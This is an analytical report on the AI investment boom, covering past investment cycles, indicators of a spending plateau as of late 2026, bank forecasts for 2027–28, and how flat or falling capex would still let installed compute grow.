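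AI research slowed in both periods but never stopped. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and by the late 1990s banks were using these networks to read cheques. Epoch AI's historical data suggest that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled roughly every 20 months from the 1950s to about 2010. Researchers benefited from chips that other industries were paying to improve. Those industries would help less now, because spending on AI funds much of the progress in chips.

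### The pause of 2022–23

The most recent pause was a 3% dip in the five-firm total in 2023, which hid a shift towards AI. Wachter and Wachter's figures for each company show that one firm caused the dip.

| Capex | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64bn | $53bn | $83bn |
| Alphabet | $31bn | $32bn | $53bn |
| Microsoft | $24bn | $28bn | $44bn |
| Meta | $31bn | $28bn | $39bn |
| Oracle | $5bn | $9bn | $7bn |

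Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and cut back in 2023. Spending at the other four companies rose by about 7% in total. Meta reduced its budget slightly after its share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022.

US GDP grew by nearly 3% in 2023, so a weak economy wasn't the cause. Interest rates were rising fast and investors wanted technology companies to cut costs, but the companies still had plenty of cash. Higher rates may have made them more careful about investing without forcing them to stop.

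Frontier training didn't slow down. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023, and Google announced its Gemini models that December. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Gemini model used about 20 times as much training compute as PaLM, Google's April 2022 model. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled, from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year, although its largest customers' total capex didn't grow.

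AI was then such a small part of these budgets that companies could spend more on it while cutting spending on warehouses and offices. They have much less room to do that today. If ordinary business spending is still about $155 billion a year, cutting all of it would fund only about a one-quarter increase in AI spending.

### What carries over to AI

The investment company Vanguard compares booms by how far investment rose as a share of GDP. Railways and post-war car manufacturing each added about 1.3 percentage points and peaked around their fifth year. Telecoms added nearly 1.2 points and peaked between the fifth and sixth years. Oil and gas added slightly more but peaked between the third and fourth. AI had added about 1.1 points after a similar number of years.

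On that measure, AI investment is close to the level at which other booms peaked. Wachter and Wachter's series shows a larger rise, of 1.8 points, partly because it includes spending outside the United States. In their series, AI spending is well above the telecoms peak but about a third of what Britain spent on railways in 1847.

If AI investment followed the timing of the booms in Vanguard's chart, it would peak within about two years. That fits JPMorgan's forecast of a plateau in 2028, but the chart is weak evidence because Vanguard chose booms that had already peaked. A boom that kept growing for 15 years might never appear on such a chart because it would not look like a cycle.

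Railway and telecom investment both fell by about 25% in the first year after their peaks. After two years, railway investment was down by 44% and telecom investment by 60%. If AI investment peaked in 2027 at Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion and then fell at these rates, it would be about $820 billion in 2028 and $440–610 billion in 2029. Even in the first year of a severe bust, AI spending would probably be close to its 2026 level.

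Chips wear out or become outdated much faster than the assets left by earlier booms. A railway company could stop building and still run trains on the same track for decades, and telecom companies could leave fibre unused until they needed it. If AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, less than a third remains after four years, so AI companies would have to keep buying chips just to maintain capacity. Spending is therefore less likely to fall close to zero, but a long slump would damage AI capacity more than the telecom crash damaged the internet. Data-centre buildings and power connections last longer, which would make a later recovery cheaper.

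Today's largest builders are also richer than the companies behind earlier booms. Many railway shareholders had put in savings they couldn't afford to lose, and telecom companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Microsoft and Alphabet could lose most of their AI investment and still have profitable businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fall back on, and they spend heavily on compute, unlike the dot-com start-ups. If investors stopped funding AI developers, data-centre owners would lose far more business than equipment makers did when venture capital became scarce in 2001.

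Revenue growth is the strongest reason to expect a better outcome for AI. Railway revenue grew by about 12% a year from 1847 to 1852, while revenue at the leading AI developers has recently been doubling or tripling each year. The price of renting AI chips has also risen this year, whereas railways were earning less per mile even before investment in them peaked. But fast growth in use didn't prevent a glut at the telecom companies, whose traffic doubled every year while capacity grew far faster. A large improvement in chips or algorithms could create a similar glut of AI computing capacity, unless cheaper AI attracts enough new demand.

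Interest rates rose before or during the railway and telecom peaks and the pause of 2022–23. Central banks often raise rates late in a boom, so the higher rates may not have caused investment to fall. Still, the current rise in borrowing costs is more like the conditions before earlier declines than slow growth in Europe or Japan is.

A weak economy was not the main reason the boom ended in any of the six cases. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few observations, adds one to the number of times something happened and divides by the number of cases plus two. This gives (0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or about 12%, as the chance that a weak economy would be the main cause if the AI boom ended. Six cases are too few to rule out a much higher figure. If the true chance were 40%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of finding no such case among six. The sample is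 also hand-picked, two of the cases concern government research budgets, and the two AI cases are closely related.

The 12% is not an estimate of how much AI spending would fall if a recession began next year. That seems to depend mostly on how far along the boom is when the recession starts. British railway companies kept building through the depression of the late 1830s because they had projects under way that still looked worth finishing. When the 2001 recession began, telecom companies already had far more capacity than their customers used, and many had no reason or money to build more.

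## Which indicators to watch, and what they show at the end of 2026

The table lists ten indicators that help to judge how far along the AI boom is, since no single figure shows this. The lead times are rough estimates of how long before total AI spending each indicator tends to move.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it moves | Latest reading | Reading that would point to a plateau | How it misleads |
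|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | What builders plan to spend | 1–4 quarters | About $730bn for the four largest in 2026; Alphabet plans much more in 2027 | At least two of the four plan flat or lower spending | Accounting changes and late deliveries alter it |
| Cloud growth and order backlogs | Demand for rented computing | Growth: little or no lead; new orders: 2–4 quarters | Google Cloud +103%, Azure +48%, AWS +39%; Microsoft's backlog flat | Growth slows although capacity is available, and backlogs shrink | A few AI developers place many of the orders |
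| Free cash flow | Builders' need for outside money | Up to 2 years | Third quarter: Alphabet −$9bn, Amazon about −$35bn, Meta −$2bn, Microsoft +$19bn | It stays negative and builders struggle to raise money | It improves when companies stop building |
| Bond spreads and default insurance | Lenders' fear of losses | Days to months | Wider since October | Strong builders postpone bond sales | A flood of new bonds also widens spreads |
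| Developers' revenue | What customers pay for frontier AI | 2–4 quarters | OpenAI stuck near $50bn a year; Anthropic $17bn in the third quarter | Combined revenue stops growing for two quarters | Companies count revenue differently |
| Funding rounds and listings | Investors' willingness to pay for growth | 6–12 months | Anthropic raised $81bn; OpenAI cut its round | A leading developer can't raise money, or must accept a lower valuation than last time | Investors' mood can change within weeks |
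| Chip rental prices and use | Whether compute is scarce | Weeks to months | Prices up about 30% in 2026 | Prices fall quickly and chips stand idle | Older chips get cheaper even in a boom |
| Chip orders | Equipment on its way | 2–4 quarters | Oracle expects to prepay $20–25bn for components | Buyers cancel orders or delay deliveries | Buyers order too much when chips are scarce |
| Business adoption | How widely companies pay for AI | A year or more | 11,900 large customers at Anthropic, up from 950 | Existing customers spend less | Customer counts hide how much each one spends |
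| Project cancellations | Plans that builders give up | 1–2 years | New York has paused large new data centres; Alibaba may build less than planned | Builders abandon sites that have power and permits | Local opposition also stops projects that have customers |

### Builders' plans and orders

The largest builders still forecast higher spending in their guidance. Alphabet's finance chief told analysts that the company would spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026 (CNA, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). Microsoft expects capex above $50 billion in the December quarter and further increases in early 2027 (NDTV Profit, *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*, 2026).

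Microsoft also shows how guidance can mislead. In July, it cut its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its plans hadn't changed. It had started to spread long data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers reported capex, according to CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (2026). Late deliveries then reduced the forecast by another $5 billion, so the total alone showed a cut of more than 10%. Meta's range rose during the year. It was $115–135 billion in January, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026), and $135–145 billion in October.

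Cloud revenue is growing faster at every large provider. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Google Cloud grew by 103% in the third quarter, up from 82% in the second, Microsoft's Azure by 48%, up from 43%, and Oracle's cloud business by 62%, up from 47%. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew by 39.3%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Amazon (2026) projects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

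Google Cloud's revenue now includes direct sales of Google's own AI chips and the systems around them, so not all of its 103% growth comes from renting out computing.

Microsoft relies heavily on OpenAI. It received $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June ($24.1 billion in total). The extra $4 billion could explain a third or more of the year-on-year increase of about $10.8 billion in Azure's quarterly revenue, although some of the money is a share of OpenAI's revenue and not payment for computing. The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show* bases its estimate, which covers the year to June, on partial disclosures.

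Order backlogs give a weaker signal than revenue. ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion in September, almost the same as in June, after growing by about $50 billion the quarter before. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), an unsigned market commentary, adds that the value of newly signed contracts fell by 12% from a year earlier. So Microsoft is delivering on old orders about as fast as it signs new ones. One such quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a single contract with a developer can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but several in a row would lead to slower growth.

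Google Cloud's backlog is $561 billion. Oracle's is larger but riskier, because OpenAI accounts for around half of its compute backlog, according to an analyst quoted by Hu and Singh in *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*.

### Free cash flow

Alphabet has now had two quarters of negative free cash flow, its first in 22 years as a public company. The shortfall was $5.9 billion in the first quarter and $9.1 billion in the second. The second figure includes a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). Without that payment, the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion. Alphabet also held $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for seven years. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the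 September 2027 quarter, Asianet Newsable reports.

Published figures for Amazon differ because they cover different periods:

- about minus $35 billion for the third quarter, in the Jefferies report cited by NDTV Profit
- minus $61.8 billion in IT-Online, apparently for the first nine months of the year
- minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, in Amazon's own results

The nine-month loss is larger than the twelve-month one because Amazon's cash flow was strongly positive in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier (熊, 2026, *亞馬遜AI資本開支年飆82%！ Q3自由現金流轉負 盤後曾瀉逾一成*).

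Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion and had $82 billion in cash and securities. Microsoft's free cash flow was still $18.6 billion, and the company expects it to remain positive (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

Negative free cash flow doesn't by itself mean that spending is about to stop, since railway companies kept building for two years after their share prices fell. A sudden improvement in cash flow could be a worse sign, because the quickest way for Alphabet or Amazon to restore it is to cut capex.

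### Lenders and investors

Lenders are demanding higher returns from companies investing in AI. Spreads on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have widened since October, and insurance against default by Oracle or CoreWeave costs more, according to Jefferies. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months* reports that the price of insuring Meta's debt reached a record the day after its October results. CoreWeave's yield on a $3.1 billion financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, which would add about $23 million a year in interest. That is small for a company of CoreWeave's size, but the same increase on all its future borrowing would matter more.

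Demand for large technology companies' bonds had weakened by the summer. In February, investors bid for nearly five times as many bonds as the companies offered, but by July they bid for less than twice as many. Masoni (2026), in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, attributes these figures to the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. Bids still exceeded supply, so the companies could sell all the bonds they wanted to, though probably at higher interest rates.

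Neoclouds, the weakest borrowers, give the earliest warning but do little of the spending. UBS estimates that they account for about 8% of AI capex, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%. If every neocloud halved its spending, the total would fall by only about 4%. UBS therefore expects mergers and delayed projects among neoclouds, and considers a broad collapse less likely.

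Investors are still buying shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Its shares briefly fell below the listing price but were 45% above it by early December, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that, before the listing, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

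OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In October it was discussing a round of $30 billion or more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026). It has since made the round smaller and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors have become less enthusiastic, but the new valuation is still almost 50% above the previous one of $852 billion.

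Both developers need this money because they have promised to buy far more compute than they can pay for from current revenue. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, more than the $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The early payments will probably be smaller.

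Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Exame's *Receita da Anthropic salta 12 vezes, para US$ 17 bilhões* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the next twelve months and $447.5 billion by 2030. The $69.8 billion is about a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have almost nothing left from it for staff and other costs.

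Anthropic's reported net loss is a poor guide to its financial health. The company reported a loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94.3 billion of this came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became a larger liability because Anthropic had become more valuable. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

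### OpenAI's stall and the $70 billion report

OpenAI's revenue is the clearest sign of weak demand. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter. NDTV Profit calculates that the target was around $62 billion. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the main cause was the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. But they also said consumers and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected.

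In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue in September was just under $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears US$50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Hu and Singh had reported nearly $70 billion in late September, and a forecaster who still uses that figure would wrongly think that revenue has since fallen by $20 billion.

Part of the confusion came from the difference between gross and net revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps $16. Gross revenue is the full $100, with the $16 recorded as a cost, and net revenue is $84. Anthropic reports gross revenue. OpenAI leaves sales through partners such as Amazon and Google out of its run rate, so investors estimated what it would be under Anthropic's method and got $40 billion for August, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT,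 ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

OpenAI then told investors that revenue had grown by 70%. Applying that growth to the $40 billion gave almost $70 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). But Hu and Singh's source measured the 70% from the beginning of July, so the August figure already included some of the growth. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives about $29 billion for early July, which fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $27 billion at an annual rate. Counting some of the growth twice probably caused more of the error than the switch from net to gross.

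The choice of method matters less for Anthropic. Partners brought in half of its revenue last year, and it pays them about 16% of what they bring in. If they still bring in half, net revenue would be about 8% lower than gross, or $15.6 billion in the third quarter instead of $17.0 billion.

### A shift between rivals or a weaker market

OpenAI could be stalling because its customers are moving to Anthropic, or because customers in general are spending less than expected. Adding the two companies' quarterly revenue helps tell these explanations apart.

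OpenAI's third-quarter revenue isn't public. If its run rate rose steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion, it averaged about $40 billion, or roughly $10 billion for the quarter. (Microsoft received about the same amount from OpenAI that quarter, so investors must have paid for most of OpenAI's other costs.) If the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion. The table combines this with three possible results for Anthropic.

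| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $6.7bn | $11.6bn | $18.3bn | – |
| Third | about $10bn | $17.0bn | about $27bn | about 48% |
| Fourth, if Anthropic doesn't grow | $12.5bn | $17.0bn | $29.5bn | 9% |
| Fourth, if Anthropic reaches a $100bn run rate | $12.5bn | about $21bn | about $34bn | 25% |
| Fourth, if Anthropic grows by 47% again | $12.5bn | $24.9bn | $37.4bn | 39% |

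Reuters' sources expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If it did, the two companies' combined run rate would grow about half as fast as in the third quarter. Even if Anthropic matched its third-quarter growth, the total would grow more slowly than before. Growth at the two companies is therefore probably slowing, but revenue is still far from levelling off, since growth of 25% a quarter would more than double it in a year.

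Fourth-quarter revenue will also show whether OpenAI has lost business to Anthropic. If OpenAI had planned to grow steadily from $50 billion to $62 billion, its revenue for the quarter would fall about $1.5 billion short of that plan. If all of that went to Anthropic, Anthropic would take in about $23 billion instead of the $21 billion in the table. Anthropic revenue well below $21 billion would suggest a weaker market, unless Google had won the missing customers. Google says its paid interfaces process more than four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a year ago.

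Anthropic's growth may have slowed too. Its run rate passed $65 billion in July, but its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Unless July's booked revenue was much lower than the run rate suggested, August and September would have averaged around $70 billion a year. That would be modest growth for a company whose revenue grew 144% in the second quarter. This is only a hint, because run rates and booked revenue are different measures, but it makes $100 billion by the end of December look ambitious.

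Quarterly revenue is slow to show a stall in growth. OpenAI would report a 25% increase from the third quarter to the fourth even if its run rate hadn't changed since September, because revenue was much lower in July and August. The stall would be fully visible only in the results for the first quarter of 2027.

### Chips, customers and construction

The other demand indicators are stronger. Chip rental prices have risen, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. But most large customers rent chips under long contracts, so the open market covers only part of the supply, and its prices can change quickly when a few big users resell spare capacity.

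Equipment orders are also growing, though part of the growth may be precautionary. When chips are scarce, buyers order early and sometimes order more than they need, which makes demand look stronger than it is until the shortage ends. Alphabet is building up stocks of its own chips for sale, which puts pressure on its cash flow. It would be a warning sign if those stocks kept growing while chip sales did not.

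Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. These customers include more than half of the Fortune 500. Its existing business customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Such figures come from companies that gained customers, so they are weak evidence of demand across the market. Microsoft reported in July that it had over 30 million paid Copilot accounts, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, but it gave no updated figure in October.

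Builders are cancelling or delaying projects for reasons that have little to do with demand. In July, New York halted construction of large data centres for one year, the first American state to do so. The research firm Empirical estimates that about 70% of American projects face some opposition, Masoni reports. These obstacles could slow spending, but builders might move their projects elsewhere and spend the money later.

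The news from China is more relevant to whether investment will plateau. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that Alibaba recently said it might lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and that Tencent is considering how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028. Neither company has announced a cut.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters expect a large rise in 2027 and little change in 2028.

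| Forecaster | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | All AI capex | $1.4tn, up 40% | $1.5tn, up 7% |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | $1.4tn, nearly double | Level |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' AI capex | $1.2tn, up 50% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies' capex | – | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | Down about 10% |

The Morgan Stanley and Capital Economics figures come second-hand from 文's article. Wall Street forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026), but much of the spread comes from differences in which companies each firm counts. For 2028, the forecasts disagree on whether spending will grow or fall. Starting from UBS's $1.4 trillion, 12% growth would bring spending to $1.57 trillion, and a 10% fall would bring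 it to $1.26 trillion.

JPMorgan's strategists expect signs that AI investment is leveling off to appear before the end-of-year totals reflect it. They write that in one quarter of late 2027 or early 2028, the outlook for the next quarter's spending will be basically flat. They also say that money raised in 2027 mostly pays for construction in 2028, so bond sales in 2027 should give about a year's warning.

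The banks earn money from the boom they are forecasting. JPMorgan arranged $9.6 billion of construction loans for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and led a $4.25 billion bond sale for a Hut 8 data centre, according to finanzen.ch's *Billionenschwere KI-Investitionen* (2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's listing. These interests would normally encourage optimistic forecasts, so a bank's prediction of a plateau is more credible. But JPMorgan also sells bonds to investors who fear too much new debt, and its strategists tell them that level spending would make the supply of that debt more predictable. Capital Economics, the most pessimistic of the five, sells research and doesn't arrange loans or listings.

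Past forecasts of hyperscaler spending were too low. Between January and September, JPMorgan raised its 2026 forecast for the five largest American hyperscalers from $524 billion to $697 billion. The companies now look likely to spend roughly $800 billion, so the January forecast was about a third below the likely total. In July, UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion this year, but the guidance of just four companies now totals about $730 billion.

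In July, UBS expected hyperscalers' capex to grow by 6% in 2028. It has since raised its spending totals, but it now expects all AI capex to grow by only 7% that year. Analysts often assume that fast growth will fade two years ahead, and when it doesn't, they postpone the slowdown by a year. This is a reason to doubt the exact date of the forecast slowdown. If JPMorgan's forecast for 2028 is wrong by a third in either direction, spending could be anywhere between $930 billion and $1.9 trillion.

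### UBS's turning-point signs

UBS has named three signs that a lasting turn in AI investment could be near. They are more useful than its spending totals because anyone can check them.

The first is a meaningful slowdown in AI developers' revenue growth. OpenAI already fits this description, and Anthropic's growth has slowed too.

UBS would also worry if cloud companies' equipment stood idle more often, but Microsoft is still short of capacity. The remaining warning sign would be AI getting cheaper without usage growing enough to fill the new data centres. Amazon's figures suggest the opposite so far. Bedrock, its service for running AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that the price per token fell by more than half and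 that total spending still rose steeply.

UBS would also reconsider its forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, if larger investments stopped producing correspondingly better models, or if worse financial conditions made hyperscalers less willing to invest. GPT-6.2's poor reception is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because customers had welcomed GPT-6 only a few months earlier. Wider spreads are a sign of worsening financial conditions, but the hyperscalers are still raising their budgets.

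### A rule for combining the indicators

Adding up all the warnings would exaggerate the danger, because many of them concern the same company. OpenAI's stalled revenue, its smaller funding round and doubts about Oracle's backlog all depend on how well OpenAI is doing. A better rule has three steps:

1. Count all the warnings that depend on one company as a single warning.
2. Divide the others into demand (developers' combined revenue, cloud growth, rental prices and adoption) and money (free cash flow, spreads, funding rounds and listings).
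3. Call demand or money weak only when at least two of its indicators, from different companies, have given a plateau reading for two quarters in a row.

| Demand | Money | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Spending keeps growing |
| Strong | Weak | Neoclouds and developers cut back, while hyperscalers take over some of their projects; total growth slows |
| Weak | Strong | Existing contracts keep spending up for two to four quarters, then it levels off |
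| Weak | Weak | Spending levels off or falls within about a year |

Capex guidance, chip orders and backlogs show whether companies have responded to changes in demand and funding. If guidance is still rising when both are weak, companies will probably cut it.

Rental prices deserve more weight than cloud growth. A fall in the price of capacity is better evidence of a glut, because internet use kept growing throughout the telecoms crash.

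In early December 2026, demand is strong except at OpenAI. Financing is tighter than in the summer, but it doesn't count as weak by this rule because builders with negative cash flow can still sell bonds and shares. These indicators therefore point to continued growth in 2027, with less room for disappointment than a year ago. The results due in early 2027 could change this, especially if they show that Anthropic took in less than $21 billion in the fourth quarter or that two of the four largest builders plan flat spending.

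Even if the indicators pointed to a plateau, that wouldn't show that a weak economy had caused it. Advertising and retail income would also have to weaken, and so far they haven't. Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter. Google's search advertising slowed, but the company blames its new AI search mode, which carries few adverts so far. Amazon's total sales growth was about four percentage points lower because its Prime Day sale moved to the second quarter in most large countries. Amazon expects advertising growth to rise from 12% to the high teens in the fourth quarter, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026).

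## How a cut in spending becomes a cut in computing power

If AI capital spending levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan expects, the world's AI compute will keep growing for years. Flat spending still adds new compute every year, and each dollar buys more compute than it did the year before. Data centres already under construction will also keep opening for another one to three years.

### A worked example

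Suppose spending doubles every year and then stays flat. Price-performance, the compute that one dollar of hardware buys, grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, and chips last five years.

1. During the boom, purchases of new compute grow 2.8 times a year (2 × 1.4). If companies buy 100 units in the last boom year, they bought 35.7, 12.8, 4.6 and 1.6 units in the four years before it.
2. At the end of the boom the stock is the sum of those five years, about 155 units.
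3. In the next year the same money buys 140 units, and the oldest 1.6 units retire. The stock rises to 293 units, an increase of 89%.

Annual growth in the stock of computing power halves immediately from 180%, but takes until the fifth year to fall to 40%, the rate at which chips improve.

The 1.4 is now a little low. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. In current dollars, which capex totals use, the figure is 45%. The table shows how fast installed compute grows with both values, and what happens if spending halves and stays there.

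| Spending | Price-performance | Last boom year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly, then stays flat | 1.40× | 180% | 89% | 65% | 54% | 47% | 40% |
| Doubles yearly, then stays flat | 1.45× | 190% | 95% | 70% | 58% | 51% | 45% |
| Grows 70% yearly, then stays flat | 1.45× | 147% | 86% | 66% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| Doubles yearly, then halves | 1.40× | 180% | 44% | 42% | 39% | 35% | 28% |
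| Doubles yearly, then halves | 1.45× | 190% | 47% | 45% | 43% | 40% | 34% |

The third row is closest to recent history. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is what 70% growth in spending and a 45% gain in price-performance would produce.

With the 1.45 figure, the stock of computing power grows to 5.2 times its size after three years of flat spending, and to 3.1 times after three years at half the old budget. If spending had kept doubling each year, the stock would have grown to 24 times its size. So most of the loss after a halving comes from the end of spending growth rather than the cut itself. The stock then grows most slowly in the fifth year after the halving, when the large purchases of the last boom year are retired.

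Spending would have to fall by about 84% and stay at that level for five years before retirements exceeded purchases and the stock began to shrink. Even a fall as deep as the one in British railway investment would not be quite enough.

### How far to trust the price-performance figure

The 45% figure covers only three years, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. If a spending plateau began during a similarly slow period, installed compute would grow by 69% in the first year instead of 95%. If price-performance instead improved by 30% a year, Epoch AI's older rule of thumb, installed compute would grow by 79%, 57% and 45% in the first three years.

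The series also ends in December 2025, before this year's rise in component prices, so the current figure could be lower.

It covers chips but not the buildings around them. Unless construction gets more expensive, though, the cost of a whole data centre per unit of compute should fall nearly as fast as the cost of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a dollar's worth of AI chips has used roughly the same amount of electricity from one generation to the next. It therefore needs about the same amount of cooling and power equipment.

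The figure may be too low for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in arithmetic operations grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are faster at running agents than their arithmetic ratings suggest.

### How long chips last

During a boom, how long chips last hardly affects total computing power, because retiring chips are a tiny part of the stock. It matters more in a plateau. If chips lasted three years instead of five, computing power would grow by 91%, 63% and 45% in the three years after the doubling stopped, compared with 95%, 70% and 58%.

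Developers stop training frontier models on a chip long before it wears out. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Older chips can still serve customers or run smaller experiments. Owners can also keep them longer, which softens the effect of a spending cut. Meta is extending the life of some older data centres because it can't get enough new servers, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. A company short of money could do the same, although old chips use more electricity for the same work.

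### Projects already under way

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, with build times of 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it tracks. Installing the chips is faster. CoreWeave took about three months to do it in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

Part of each year's capex therefore pays for compute that arrives later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguished equipment that goes into service the same year from "setup CapEx" for future capacity.

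Construction already under way protects compute from a cut only if the builder can still buy the chips, which are most of the cost and come last. Suppose a site needs $10 billion for the building and power and $20 billion for computing equipment. Once the building is up, finishing the site costs $20 billion, while a new one would cost $30 billion. A builder that has the money will finish it and cancel sites it hasn't started. In principle, a company could cut its capex by a third by starting no new buildings, and still buy as many chips as before. About two years later, it would have nowhere to put new ones.

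A builder that loses its lenders at the same stage, most likely a neocloud, has an empty building.

### How much goes to frontier developers

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had more than 1 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world total in 2025.

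If the two companies together held 20% of the world's compute when spending levelled off, and each kept quadrupling its own each year, they would need 41% of the total after one year and 97% after two. They couldn't get that much, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use a lot of it to choose which adverts and posts to show, and other companies have their own contracts.

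It is easier to imagine the two developers doubling their share to 40% over three years. Their compute would then grow about 2.2-fold a year if world spending stayed flat for those three years, or 1.8-fold a year if it halved. After that, they would have much less room to increase their share. To keep quadrupling their compute every year without taking a larger share, they would need world spending to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

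Developers can take that larger share only by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spring, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A weak economy would make it harder for Anthropic to bid that much.

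AI progress also depends on how a developer divides its compute between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025, so research took 60% of the total.

Research's share of compute is probably lower now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $17 billion. At 2025's gross margin of 40%, serving customers would have cost more than the entire compute and infrastructure bill, so margins must have improved. Research would still get 60% of the compute only if the margin had risen to about 76%.

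A developer that needs cash will usually protect the compute that serves customers, because it brings in revenue. If the developer kept serving every customer, a 20% fall in its total compute would cut research compute by a third if research had started with 60% of the total, and by half if it had started with 40%. If customers leave, research compute can grow instead, because the developer has already committed to renting its chips for several years and can move idle ones to research for as long as it can pay the rent.

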